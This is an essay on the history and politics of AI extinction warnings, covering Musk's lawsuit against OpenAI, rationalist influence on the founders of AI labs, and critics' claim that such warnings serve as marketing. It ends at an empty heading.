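Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and the case reached a federal court in Oakland on 28 April 2026. He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of abandoning the charitable mission he had funded, and Microsoft of helping them. He wanted the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and, as Fortune (2026) reports, to send $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust.

As soon as he took the stand, Musk told the jurors that AI "could kill us all", with *The Terminator* as the bad outcome and *Star Trek* as the good one. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), he argued that AI would be safe only in the hands of people who were not trying to profit from it. He said he had warned "anyone and everyone", including President Obama in 2015, and that his brother had called the subject "a buzzkill". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers scolded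 him for dwelling on doomsday, according to SFist (2026). TechRadar's *This is a real risk, we all could die* describes her shutting down a debate about whether AI threatened everyone's lives.

OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, suggested that Musk's fears grew sharper whenever someone else was in charge, and asked whether anyone but Musk had ever said that the meeting with Obama was about AI safety. He did not argue that the danger was imaginary, and could hardly have done so, since OpenAI gives much the same warnings. Musk acknowledged that xAI was itself a for-profit company. Shown a 2018 term sheet for a new OpenAI structure meant to raise $10 billion, he said he had not read the fine print, and Savitt pointed out that the document was four pages long. Musk replied "Why would it be a card?" when asked about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for the document in which a developer describes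 a model's abilities and safety tests.

Musk had a large stake in sounding afraid, because his case rested on the claim that he had given money for a safety mission. His testimony about fear therefore adds little to the public warnings of 2014. Altman also had a case to win when he testified that OpenAI could raise enough money only by becoming a for-profit. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) centers on whether either man would put safety ahead of money and control. The exhibits included texts between Musk and Zuckerberg, who had once tried to talk him out of his warnings. According to SFist, by early 2025 the two were apparently plotting against OpenAI, their shared competitor.

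The nine jurors, whose verdict was advisory, took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted their finding on 18 May and dismissed his claims. The Decoder notes, citing the verdict form, that the jury answered only the questions about the time limit. It therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, let alone whether anyone's fear of AI was genuine. Musk called the result a technicality and announced an appeal.

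### The pause letter and xAI

Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter in March 2023. He had registered his new company, xAI, in Nevada on 9 March, about two weeks before the date on the letter. xAI had no model yet, so a six-month pause would have barely held it back and would have given it time to catch up. Its first model, Grok-1, came out that November and was weaker than GPT-4. The letter asked for a pause only on systems more powerful than GPT-4, so Musk could have complied without slowing down.

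The timing looks bad, and it makes his signature almost useless as evidence of what he would give up. But it does not prove bad faith, because he had been saying the same thing for nine years and had already responded to one AI laboratory he distrusted by helping to start another.

Musk has a theory of why his own AI would be safer. At the trial, he compared a superintelligent machine to a "very smart child" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He said a parent cannot control such a child once it grows up, but can instil honesty, integrity and goodness. Yudkowsky disagrees with him about instilling values. MIRI's researchers agree that nobody could control a grown superintelligence, but deny that developers know how to instil values in one. If they are right, replacing Page or Altman with Musk would change very little. Musk still argues that his company must build superintelligence first, although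 Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, could make no sense of the reason he gave in August 2026. A month later, Musk backed Amodei's call for the industry to slow down.

xAI's safety record is poor even by the standards of an industry that outside reviewers mark harshly. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4 without a safety report, as Fortune (2025) noted. Such a report tells outsiders whether the developer has tested for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon. That December the Future of Life Institute gave xAI some of the worst marks in its safety index, according to Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. Musk can't easily dismiss the institute as an enemy, since he gave it $10 million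 and signed its letter.

xAI's written policy, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), dated 30 June, commits the company to evaluating how easily people can abuse a model, whether the model tends towards behaviour such as deceiving users, and whether it has abilities useful for attacks. But earlier that month a former engineer, who now runs a think tank on AI safety, sued xAI, claiming it fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

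Other complaints are about harm Grok may already have done. *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), by the family technology reviewer Common Sense Media, rated the chatbot's overall risk "unacceptable" in January and found its age checks poor. On 1 December New Mexico's lawsuit against Musk and his companies became public. According to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026), the state alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children and that the company ignored warnings from its staff. No court has ruled on these claims.

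A person could fear extinction and still be careless about what a chatbot does to children, so these cases are weak evidence about Musk's beliefs. The missing report on Grok 4 and the low marks from the institute he once funded are stronger evidence. An owner who expected AI to become able to kill everyone would want his own company to test for dangerous abilities before each release and let outsiders see the results. Musk's fear led him to donate money and start laboratories, but it has had much less visible effect on how he runs the one he controls.

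## How far rationalist ideas reached the founders and staff of AI companies

Musk and Thiel supplied money and publicity but did not do the research. Several of the researchers had known the rationalists for years, including Shane Legg at DeepMind, Paul Christiano at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. All three took the danger seriously but disagreed with Yudkowsky about what to do.

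### DeepMind

Legg, DeepMind's co-founder and first chief scientist, got his belief in AGI from an optimist, the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He told TIME in 2023 that he had arrived at his forecast, an even chance of human-level AI by 2028, more than two decades earlier. He was then a software engineer and had just read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He went back to university in 2003, wrote a thesis called "Machine Super Intelligence" and won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian arm. He also spoke at the 2010 Summit, where Hassabis went looking for Thiel. His subject was universal measures of intelligence, according to MIRI's list of the talks, *Singularity Summit*.

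Legg knew the institute and criticised it on his blog before he started DeepMind. He wrote that it seemed to think AGI so dangerous that only a single, centrally coordinated project with a provably correct design could be safe. He thought that betting on "one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that" would almost certainly fail. He preferred a kind of venture fund that would back several teams, drop those that stalled, and work on safety in the background until one of them got close to AGI.

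In 2011, when DeepMind was about a year old and almost unknown, Legg answered a LessWrong user's questions about AI. He called it his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered germ a close second. He put the chance that humans would die out soon after human-level AI arrived at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said nobody had a good estimate. He also doubted that anyone could make AGI safe before they understood how it would work, and he feared that a secret panic among companies and governments could start an arms race. DeepMind had nothing to sell LessWrong's readers, though Legg may have hoped to recruit a few.

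He also told job applicants how soon AGI might come and what could go wrong, to "see how they react", because many people found such talk "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, said her conversations with him made her worry about her children's future. By 2023 about 600 people, a quarter of the staff, had joined an AGI discussion group that he started. Members may have joined out of enthusiasm for AGI rather than fear of it, so the group's size is weak evidence of how many employees expected a catastrophe.

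Hassabis had other role models. According to the LessWrong *Book review* of his biography, he sees himself as a pure scientist in the tradition of Newton and Einstein. He also identifies with Ender Wiggin, the boy in a science fiction novel who commands humanity's war against an alien species.

### OpenAI

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. Altman was teasing a man who considers OpenAI a disaster, so his ranking wasn't a literal claim. But the remark about DeepMind fits the story of the Summit and Thiel's investment.

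The remark about OpenAI also has some support. In early 2015, about three months before he first emailed Musk about an AI laboratory, Altman published two blog posts on the dangers of superhuman AI. He thanked several people for reading drafts, including Amodei, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* goes further and credits the "doomer" canon with inspiring Altman to found OpenAI. The founders' emails suggest that they also wanted to beat Google.

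OpenAI then hired people from the same circle, including Christiano, who had worked on mathematical logic with MIRI and had advised Open Philanthropy since 2012. At OpenAI he led the team that worked on aligning language models. He has long argued with Yudkowsky in public, and thinks ordinary research on existing systems is much more likely to make AI safe than Yudkowsky believes.

Open Philanthropy supplied money as well as advisers. Its *OpenAI general support* (2017) records a grant of $30 million over three years, about twice what MIRI had received from Open Philanthropy by 2022 and nearly as much as Musk gave. The notice on the website of Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, mentions that OpenAI was then working mostly on advancing the state of the art. The grant was still meant to reduce the risks of advanced AI. It gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's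 board, where he and one other member would oversee safety and governance.

Karnofsky had changed his mind slowly. According to Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott's *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (2025), he declined to recommend a grant to Yudkowsky's institute in 2011, although he agreed with many of its most controversial views. He doubted that its staff had rare insight, because few people in a position to judge had endorsed them. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and an open letter from the Future of Life Institute helped to persuade him. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the problem than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

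He was also close to the people he was funding. Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela and lived in the same house as Amodei, who worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. These ties make it hard to treat the grantmaker's good opinion of OpenAI as independent, though they don't show that the grant was a favour.

Effective altruists' influence on OpenAI's board did not give them much influence over the company. In November 2023, after Karnofsky had left, a board that included two directors with links to effective altruism dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit, and he was back within five days. Many of them stood to lose money if a planned share sale fell through, so their threat is weak evidence of their views on extinction risk. But a workforce of mostly committed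 rationalists or effective altruists would probably have split more evenly.

### Anthropic

Amodei's early views are unusually well documented. On 27 October 2013 he, Karnofsky and the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to question MIRI's strategy. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) is a transcript of the meeting. Karnofsky opened by saying that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often told each other they couldn't believe what MIRI was doing.

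Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not going to solve the problem, so MIRI would have to. He had little hope of handing safety results to whichever project was about to destroy the world thirty years later, because its builders would need to have designed for safety from the start. Amodei asked whether it would be unsafe to build a larger AI that included a vision system Google might produce within ten or twenty years, using statistical methods whose inner workings nobody fully understood. He was "skeptical" that such methods necessarily made an AI dangerous. Yudkowsky answered that he was basically happy with the statistical learning of the day, but would worry much more about the same algorithms running on "a moon-sized computer".

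Amodei did agree with Yudkowsky that an error in the part of an AI that rewrites itself could permanently distort its purpose, replying, "Right, clearly." So by 2013, three years before he joined OpenAI, Amodei knew the extinction argument in detail and accepted an important part of it. He rejected MIRI's belief that safety had to be designed in from the lowest level, which helps to explain how he could take Yudkowsky's problem seriously and still go on to train large neural networks.

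He also belonged to the effective altruism movement and was an early signer of its pledge to give away a tenth of one's income. In 2021 he, Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, whose first investors came largely from the same circle.

Jaan Tallinn led the first funding round, which raised $124 million, and Moskovitz joined it. Tallinn is the clearest case of a funder who adopted the belief from the rationalists, since he has said that Yudkowsky's essays persuaded him. In August 2011 he repeated the warning at a physics conference in Copenhagen. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who was in the audience, wrote in *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011) that he had no doubt people would soon create a superior AI and feared it would wipe out humanity.

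Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then effective altruism's most famous donor, led Anthropic's second funding round in April 2022. He invested about $500 million of the $580 million raised, and his investment made up roughly 70% of all the money Anthropic had raised by then. FTX collapsed that November. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later, after prosecutors traced part of the Anthropic money to his customers' deposits. His shares had no voting rights, and FTX's bankruptcy estate sold them in 2024 for about $1.3 billion.

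Anthropic now plays these links down. Daniela Amodei told Wired in March 2025 that she was no expert on effective altruism, did not identify with the label and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". By then she was married to Karnofsky, who had co-founded two of the movement's main organisations and had recently joined Anthropic's staff. Some effective altruists objected that the company was not being fully honest about its origins, and they had a point. Bankman-Fried had made the name an embarrassment, so Anthropic had good reason to drop it. The company still advertises its concern for safety, which may help to sell its models, but it does so without using the movement's name.

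### What researchers have found inside the community

The careers of a few founders may not be typical. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examines how the wider community finds and keeps its members. It covers the community's web forums, careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. To show how these fit together, it describes an imaginary computing student who joins a reading group, discovers the forums and decides to spend a career reducing the risks of AI. The student takes a job building language models and reads the forums' safety papers in the evenings.

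They say the community keeps its influence because members like this one spread through companies, universities and policy organisations. Bankman-Fried's Future Fund sped this up in 2022 by paying for organisations, research and media projects that carried the ideas to outsiders. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, cites another of their observations, that members rely heavily on trust and reputation. The friendships behind the OpenAI grant fit that description.

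Fieldwork of this kind can show how somebody gets from a forum to a frontier AI company, but not how many employees took that route. Ahmed and colleagues chose places where the community was already active, so they were bound to find its influence there. A study of a random sample of OpenAI's engineers might have found much less.

Interviews are better at showing why people joined. Taillandier and colleagues draw on about 60 interviews with people in effective altruism, existential risk research and transhumanism, a movement to transform the human condition through technology. One graduate student had rejected the arguments about AI because they seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind after thinking about how much the welfare of future people should count. A computer science professor said a better person might work on AI safety, but if he did, he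 would lose his funding and be unable to support his students. Another interviewee hoped the concern with the far future was not "the fad of a weird longtermist cult".

The interviewees sound sincere and sometimes unsure of themselves, which would be unlikely if they were inventing a danger for profit. However, the interviewers sought out people in the movement, and most of the interviews date from before ChatGPT, when there was less money to be made from the subject. The interviews are therefore weak evidence of why somebody joined a frontier company in 2026.

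However, *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that catastrophic risk, the main public justification for AI safety research, was almost absent from 2,182 papers in the field published from 2020 to 2025. Of those papers, 72% were about three technical subjects: how models work inside, how to attack them, and how to train them to behave. Most of the authors may be ordinary machine-learning researchers who do not think much about extinction, or the people who do may publish elsewhere. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside the universities, and a count of peer-reviewed papers would miss much of what they write there. Someone who fears extinction can also write a paper about the inside of a neural network without mentioning that fear, as Olah's career suggests.

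### The case that the influence is overstated

In February 2021, The New York Times described Slate Star Codex as a window into the Silicon Valley psyche. The economist Noah Smith thought this was nonsense and tried to work out how many people in Silicon Valley could have read the blog.

Smith began with three measures of the blog's audience. About 8,000 people had answered its 2020 reader survey, about 7,500 had signed a petition asking the newspaper not to print Scott Alexander's real name, and a Reddit user had put the number of regular readers at 3,400 in 2016. To be generous, Smith multiplied the largest figure by four, which gave 32,000 readers. The San Francisco Bay Area had about 387,000 technology workers. If every reader had been one of them, the blog would have reached 8.3% of those workers.

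If Smith's multiplier was about right, the true share must have been lower, because only 40% of the survey's respondents worked in computing. Counting only them cuts the 32,000 readers to 12,800 and the share to 3.3%, and excluding programmers who lived elsewhere, such as in London or Bangalore, would lower it further. But the multiplier was a guess, because nobody knows what fraction of readers fill in a long survey. If it was one in ten, the blog had 80,000 readers, of whom 32,000 worked in computing, and the share could still be 8.3% if they all lived near San Francisco. Smith's number is a reasonable rough estimate, but it isn't a strict maximum.

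It also concerns a different question from the one about AI companies. Smith was disputing that the blog had spread right-wing politics through the whole technology industry, most of which has nothing to do with AGI. An average across 387,000 workers is no evidence about the few dozen people who founded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Altman told the newspaper that the blog was essential reading among "the people inventing the future", and Smith accepts that Altman was a fan. Smith also wrote that the only major rationalist he could find in technology was Yudkowsky, "sort of" an AI researcher. He had overlooked Christiano, who had left OpenAI only weeks before.

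Sceptics have a better argument, which is that the fear of machines taking over is older than the rationalist movement. Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.* showed robots exterminating people. Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that we should expect them to take control. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 of a coming catastrophe, "the dominance of the machine". I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965. People could pick up the fear without reading Yudkowsky, as Musk did from Hassabis.

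But in all those decades hardly anyone founded a company or gave away a fortune because of Turing's remark. The rationalists and effective altruists added a detailed argument, a conference, research jobs and donors to pay for them. These reached very few people, but some of those people later ran the companies. The influence on founders, early investors and safety researchers is well documented, and it often changed what they did with their careers or money. The influence on the technology industry at large was slight. The many thousands of engineers and salespeople who have joined the frontier companies since ChatGPT probably fall in between, but nobody has surveyed them well enough to know.

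### Why a movement that feared superintelligence helped to build it

In 2010 few AI researchers believed that anyone could build superintelligence. Legg says that Hinton and Bengio both thought him "pretty crazy" for his forecast. The rationalists spent years arguing that superintelligence was possible, that it would matter more than anything else, and that it would probably kill everyone. Someone who accepted the first two claims but rejected the third had a good reason to start an AI company.

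People who accepted the danger could still reason, roughly as Altman did to Musk in 2015, that someone careful should build the technology first. But people who reasoned this way did not always trust each other, so they added competitors to the race they feared. OpenAI's founders did not trust DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they did not trust its leaders with the technology.

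Their donors faced the same problem. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a scholarly survey of the donors, notes a tension between trying to make AI safer and supporting laboratories that make it more capable. Open Philanthropy accepted that tension in return for a seat on OpenAI's board. Tallinn bought shares in DeepMind and Anthropic, hoping to steer them towards safety, and told Semafor in 2023 that he thought he had failed.

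Safety research also made AI easier to sell. In 2017 Christiano, Legg, Amodei and three colleagues, who wanted AI to do what people intend, published a way to teach it a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. People choose the better of two attempts by the system, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the system then learns to produce what that model predicts people will prefer. OpenAI later used the method to turn a language model that continued a text into one that answers questions helpfully, and released the result as ChatGPT.

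Some rationalists defend their part in this by arguing that, without founders who had at least heard the warnings, AGI would have come from a hedge fund or from a technology giant with no interest in safety. They may be right that someone else would have built it. By the end of 2013 Google, Facebook and the Chinese search company Baidu were all hiring researchers in deep learning, the technique behind today's models, and none of them needed Yudkowsky to convince them of its value. The rationalists probably brought the race forward by some years and strongly influenced who led it.

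## The case that talk of extinction promotes AI companies

Once these companies had products to sell, critics began to argue that the companies' warnings helped sell them. The argument grew out of an older complaint that people outside the industry, mostly academics, journalists and campaigners, seemed to be advertising the technologies they meant to attack.

### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in an early 2021 essay, "You're Doing It Wrong", for criticism that feeds on a technology's hype and adds to it. Such critics accept promoters' claims that a technology will change everything, but describe the changes as harms instead of benefits. Vinsel's examples included social media, genetics and AI. He criticized *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 documentary in which the campaigner Tristan Harris said that designers'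 decisions would give two billion people thoughts they had not intended to have. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* cites Vinsel's objection that Harris gave no evidence that designers can do this. Social media companies would want advertisers to believe that designers have this power.

That February, the novelist Cory Doctorow applied the word to technologists themselves on his blog, Pluralistic. He wrote that when one of them confesses to being an evil genius, the point is the claim to genius. His example was AI scientists who say they are about to cause mass unemployment. They sound remorseful, but they are also promising that their AI will work.

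Doctorow gave a fuller example in 2022, after Barack Obama blamed social media algorithms for radicalising people. Google and Facebook charge advertisers extra because they say their systems can change what people do. Yet when Facebook tried to get 61 million users to vote, it added only about 280,000 voters, less than half of one per cent. Obama was therefore crediting the companies with a power they had not demonstrated, and Doctorow suggested in Pluralistic that Google could quote him in its sales literature. Doctorow also allowed that the companies might themselves believe they had a "mind control ray".

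Scholars of AI soon adopted the term "criti-hype". *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) cites it in a discussion of AI products that do not do what their makers claim. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) shows how criti-hype could lead to bad law. In 2021 Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments would use emotion recognition software to accurately pick out dissidents in public places. The science suggests that software cannot reliably read emotions from faces. A ban on police use at protests would still let employers screen job applicants with the same faulty software, and the senator's fear would help the software's makers persuade employers that it works.

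By the time Vinsel was a guest on Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, the hosts were applying his term "criti-hype" to predictions of human extinction. The term's meaning also changed. Vinsel was complaining about critics who gained nothing from a company's sales, so he was accusing them mainly of carelessness. Jones, writing in October 2026, defines criti-hype as exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of technology, which makes it something an industry does on purpose.

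Under either definition, criticism counts as criti-hype only if the hype it repeats is false. If emotion recognition worked, Merkley's warning would be ordinary criticism. So anyone who calls a warning of extinction criti-hype has to show separately that AI will not become as powerful as the warning assumes. That was easier to argue in 2021 than it is now, because AI has since advanced faster than most sceptics expected.

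### Merchant's column

In the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023), Brian Merchant asked why OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would keep telling the public how much his own product worried him. Altman had just said he was "a little bit scared" of a technology that OpenAI was selling to consumers for $20 a month and to Microsoft in a $10 billion deal. Merchant answered that fear would not drive customers away from a company selling "fearsome power".

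Merchant argued that frightening talk makes people curious enough to try the chatbot and encourages other companies to sign large contracts, which he expected to matter far more to OpenAI than individual subscriptions. He drew on the historian David Noble, who found that managers in the 1970s and 1980s automated their factories largely because they were afraid of missing out. If they thought competitors were about to adopt a machine, they bought it whether or not it was useful. Merchant argued that OpenAI could make frightening claims credibly because it had spent years as a cautious research nonprofit that kept some of its models secret.

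Noble's history supports only part of this argument. Merchant's best example is a working paper by OpenAI and University of Pennsylvania researchers, which estimated that language models could affect at least half the tasks in about 19% of jobs. A manager who reads that estimate has a reason to buy AI before his competitors do, but a warning that AI may kill everyone gives him no reason to think it will cut his wage bill. Merchant treats the power to "remake" the world and the power to "unmake" it as one sales pitch, but most of his evidence is about the power to remake it.

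In *Is OpenAI Cultivating Fear to Sell AI?*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed Merchant for a podcast less than three weeks later. Merchant said he did not know whether the strategy was fully conscious, but he thought OpenAI's leaders must by then have noticed a feedback loop in which each apocalyptic statement brought them more news coverage. Even Musk's demand that someone stop them added to the publicity.

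Hendrix shared Merchant's suspicions but pointed out that it had taken about two decades and many subpoenas to make social media executives discuss the harm their products did, whereas OpenAI was volunteering such information. Merchant gave the company some credit for that, but asked why its claims had become most apocalyptic, and its research most secretive, just when it stood to make the most money. His point about secrecy was fair, but Altman had already made apocalyptic claims in blog posts in 2015, before OpenAI was founded.

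### The revival in 2026

Critics made the argument again after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and a colleague, Evan Hubinger, then estimated a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within about ten years. On 16 September, Marx, who hosts the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, wrote that stories of rogue AI "generate press and impress potential investors", and that the companies' environmental damage was the greater threat. The same day, in Jacobin, Richard Seymour argued that insiders who give such warnings are claiming supreme importance for their own work, and that the fantasy distracts people from harm that AI is already doing.

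The science writer Philip Ball went further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calling extinction a story that the AI industry itself had imposed. This is historically wrong, because the story is older than the industry. His claim is easier to defend if he means that the industry has made the story famous, since the public paid it little attention until the heads of large companies repeated it.

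Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, gave the most careful version of this argument in October. He wrote that AI is extremely expensive to build and that nobody yet knows whether it will be profitable. OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering stock market listings that could value them at a trillion dollars. He argued that investors who pay such prices must believe they are buying the most powerful technology in history, and that warnings of extinction make AI sound that powerful. The warnings also imply, he joked, that AI can handle work emails.

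Serazio also points out that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed the pause letter of March 2023. The timing shows that the warnings did not scare investors off, but not that they attracted any. ChatGPT had come out four months before the letter, and its popularity could explain the investment on its own.

### Four steps from a warning to a sale

These writers describe a similar process, though none of them sets out all of it. Someone at an AI company warns that AI is immensely powerful. News media repeat the warning at no cost to the company, and investors, customers and possible recruits infer that the company's product is valuable. The person who gave the warning also gains a reputation as the responsible one to build AI. Each of these steps could fail and needs its own evidence.

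A warning can promote a company only if the audience connects the power it describes with that company. A general statement that AI is dangerous promotes the whole industry at best, including competitors who stayed silent. The 2023 statement on extinction, for example, did not name a product. Altman has tended to place the danger in the near future. Techdirt quotes him saying that current tools "aren't very scary" but that scary ones may not be far off. Because that claim is about what OpenAI will have later, it should impress investors more than people choosing a chatbot today.

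The best supported step in the argument is that warnings bring companies free publicity. Jones complains that journalists repeat the round numbers without asking for evidence, and that companies would pay heavily for a tenth of the coverage. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* cites a Reuters Institute study of the British press, which found that more than half of articles about AI focused on new industry products, that 12% mentioned Musk, and that reporters rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to a problem. But the study dates from 2018 and concerned AI coverage in general, so it cannot show that warnings get gentler treatment than other news. In 2026 editors also published a good deal of scepticism about the warnings. The news site Zeteo commissioned Marx's essay to run alongside one by Nate Soares that took the threat seriously. A proper test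 would compare the amount and tone of coverage after a warning with coverage after an ordinary product launch.

The hardest step to establish is that people infer AI's value from its danger. Even if people think more highly of AI after hearing a warning, a plain boast might have impressed them just as much. An experimenter could tell one group that a company's next model may outperform every scientist, and tell another group the same thing but add that it may kill everyone. If the second group would pay more for the product or the shares, the warning helps to sell them; if it would pay less, the company would do better to boast. None of the critics cites an experiment like this. The evidence about recruits is somewhat better, since OpenAI's founders did use their mission to attract researchers. But that mission was to benefit humanity, and their launch announcement was not primarily a warning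 of disaster.

Altman has come close to describing the last step himself. In a March 2023 ABC News interview, which Hendrix plays at the start of the podcast, he gave his fear as a reason to trust him, saying that if he were not a little scared, people should not trust him or should be unhappy that he had the job. He also contrasted OpenAI with less careful rivals, saying that other developers would not put on "some of the safety limits that we put on it". Brockman's private remark about the "moral high ground" suggests that he saw the value of a reputation for caution. To show that this reputation helped OpenAI, a critic would need to find customers, employees or officials who chose the company over an equally capable competitor because of its warnings.

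By Jones's own account, this last step may now be failing. He writes that he can no longer tell whether a newly announced catastrophe is real or whether a stock market listing is coming. If many people feel the same way, the companies are losing the public's trust even though they still get coverage.

### Deceit and unintended advertising

Some of these critics imply that the speakers don't believe their own warnings. An opinion piece in Scientific American accuses corporate laboratories of "posturing" and of using fearmongering language to direct regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. Proving deceit requires evidence of what the speakers privately think, such as a message in which an executive admits that the danger is invented. The emails from OpenAI's early years contain no such admission. The allegation is also difficult to make against employees who gain nothing from the company's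 publicity, and even Marcus took Coxon's account of his colleagues' thinking seriously.

Serazio's argument allows for the warnings to be sincere. He writes that the "doomsday handwringing" of Coxon, Amodei and others is part of the sale, "intentional or not", and that a real risk and a rewarding stock market listing can exist together. New Lines Magazine similarly notes that Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried kept their names in the press by sounding the alarm, but that they might actually believe their warnings.

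This version is much easier to defend, but it gives people less reason to dismiss a warning. Suppose an engineer becomes convinced that her employer's next model could kill everyone. She cannot say so without implying that the model is very powerful, so by Serazio's standard she is advertising it whatever her motives, even if she resigns, gives up her shares and asks the government to close the company. If every warning is an advertisement, calling one an advertisement does not help anyone tell true warnings from false ones.

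### Why anyone would buy a lethal product

Most companies try hard to avoid giving the impression that their products kill people. Airlines, for example, do not use the risk of crashes to advertise the speed of their planes. If talk of extinction helps sell AI, its buyers must differ in some way from ordinary customers.

Merchant attributed the general public's interest to curiosity, telling Hendrix that people want to try a thing that could change the world, perhaps especially if it is "potentially bad". This may explain why somebody opens a free chatbot, but it doesn't explain well why a bank would sign a contract, since its lawyers will ask who pays if something goes wrong. More likely, the bank buys the product because it assumes that the warning applies to some future system and that the version on offer is safe.

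Investors have a better reason not to be deterred by the warnings. A purely selfish investor might think there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, and that buying a few shares will not change the odds. If the worst happens, he will die whether or not he bought them, so he need only consider what the shares will be worth in the other 90% of cases. If the warning has also persuaded him that AI will be able to do almost any job, the shares will look more attractive than before. This reasoning weakens as the odds get worse, and someone who accepted MIRI's estimate of more than 90% might prefer to spend his money while he could. He would also have to consider that the government might respond to the warning by banning the product, in which case he could survive and lose money on the shares.

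Talk of extinction therefore works best as a sales pitch on people who believe AI will be immensely powerful but doubt that it will kill them, or at least think the chance is small enough to accept. The rationalists' warnings had the same effect on some founders of AI companies, although the rationalists weren't trying to sell anything.

Defenders of the marketing theory can reply that arms manufacturers have always sold products whose power makes them dangerous. A missile that could not kill anyone would be worthless, so a brochure that describes its destructive force helps to sell it. The comparison works well for some of the dangers that AI companies describe. For example, Altman has warned that people could use the models for cyberattacks. An army or intelligence agency might want a model with that ability, and a company that feared attack might buy the same model to defend itself.

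The comparison with arms sales works badly for extinction. A missile's buyer expects to use it on somebody else, whereas a superintelligence of the kind Yudkowsky fears would kill its owners too. Arms dealers don't advertise missiles that might destroy the country that launches them. Nuclear weapons are the closest parallel. Governments built them largely because they feared that an enemy would have them first, even though they knew a war could destroy their own countries. Altman used the same reasoning when he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" to Musk. But a government in that position buys the weapon despite the danger to itself, and would pay more for one without that danger.

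Security companies also profit from fear, but an AI company that warns of extinction is offering protection against something it is building itself. That offer can still appeal to people who think somebody will build the technology anyway and want the most careful company to get there first. Hendrix suggested to Merchant that OpenAI could raise money by asking for enough capital to develop the technology safely. The offer would lose its appeal if those people came to believe that governments could stop everyone from building the technology.

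### What the argument predicts

The loosest form of the marketing argument fits whatever a company does. It treats warnings of catastrophe as advertisements for the company's power, and silence as a way to protect sales by hiding the danger, as tobacco companies did. Hendrix's objection about social media illustrates the problem, because critics had spent years attacking executives for saying too little. Meta's leaders did not sign the 2023 statement and its chief scientist mocked the idea of extinction, yet Meta wanted investors and recruits as much as OpenAI did. A critic can reply that Meta had a different marketing strategy, but then the theory no longer predicts which companies will give warnings.

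More specific versions of the argument do make predictions. One, which follows from Merchant's question about timing, is that companies that warn of extinction to raise money should warn more when they are raising it. This is difficult to test because the largest AI companies have been raising money almost continuously since 2023, so nearly any warning will fall close to a funding round.

If the warnings are marketing, companies should also talk about dangers that flatter their products and avoid the embarrassing ones. A model that could end civilisation sounds more impressive than one that invents facts or copies artists' work. Merchant and Seymour both complain that talk of extinction crowds out discussion of the embarrassing harms. OpenAI's record is mixed. Hendrix notes that it had helped to write papers on disinformation and job losses, which were unwelcome subjects, though both also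 imply that its models are good at something.

If warnings of extinction help sell AI, companies should also use them in paid advertising. In the television commercials Serazio studied, companies mostly promised efficiency and help with starting a business. A defender of the theory could reply that the warnings are meant for investors, while commercials are meant for consumers. Companies' private presentations to investors would help test that reply, because a sincere but unprofitable warning would have little reason to appear there.

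Warnings that hurt a company's business are the clearest test of its motives. A company that gives warnings only because they are profitable should soften them once they drive away customers or lead to rules it dislikes. If it keeps giving them, its leaders probably have another reason.

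## The case that the concern is sincere

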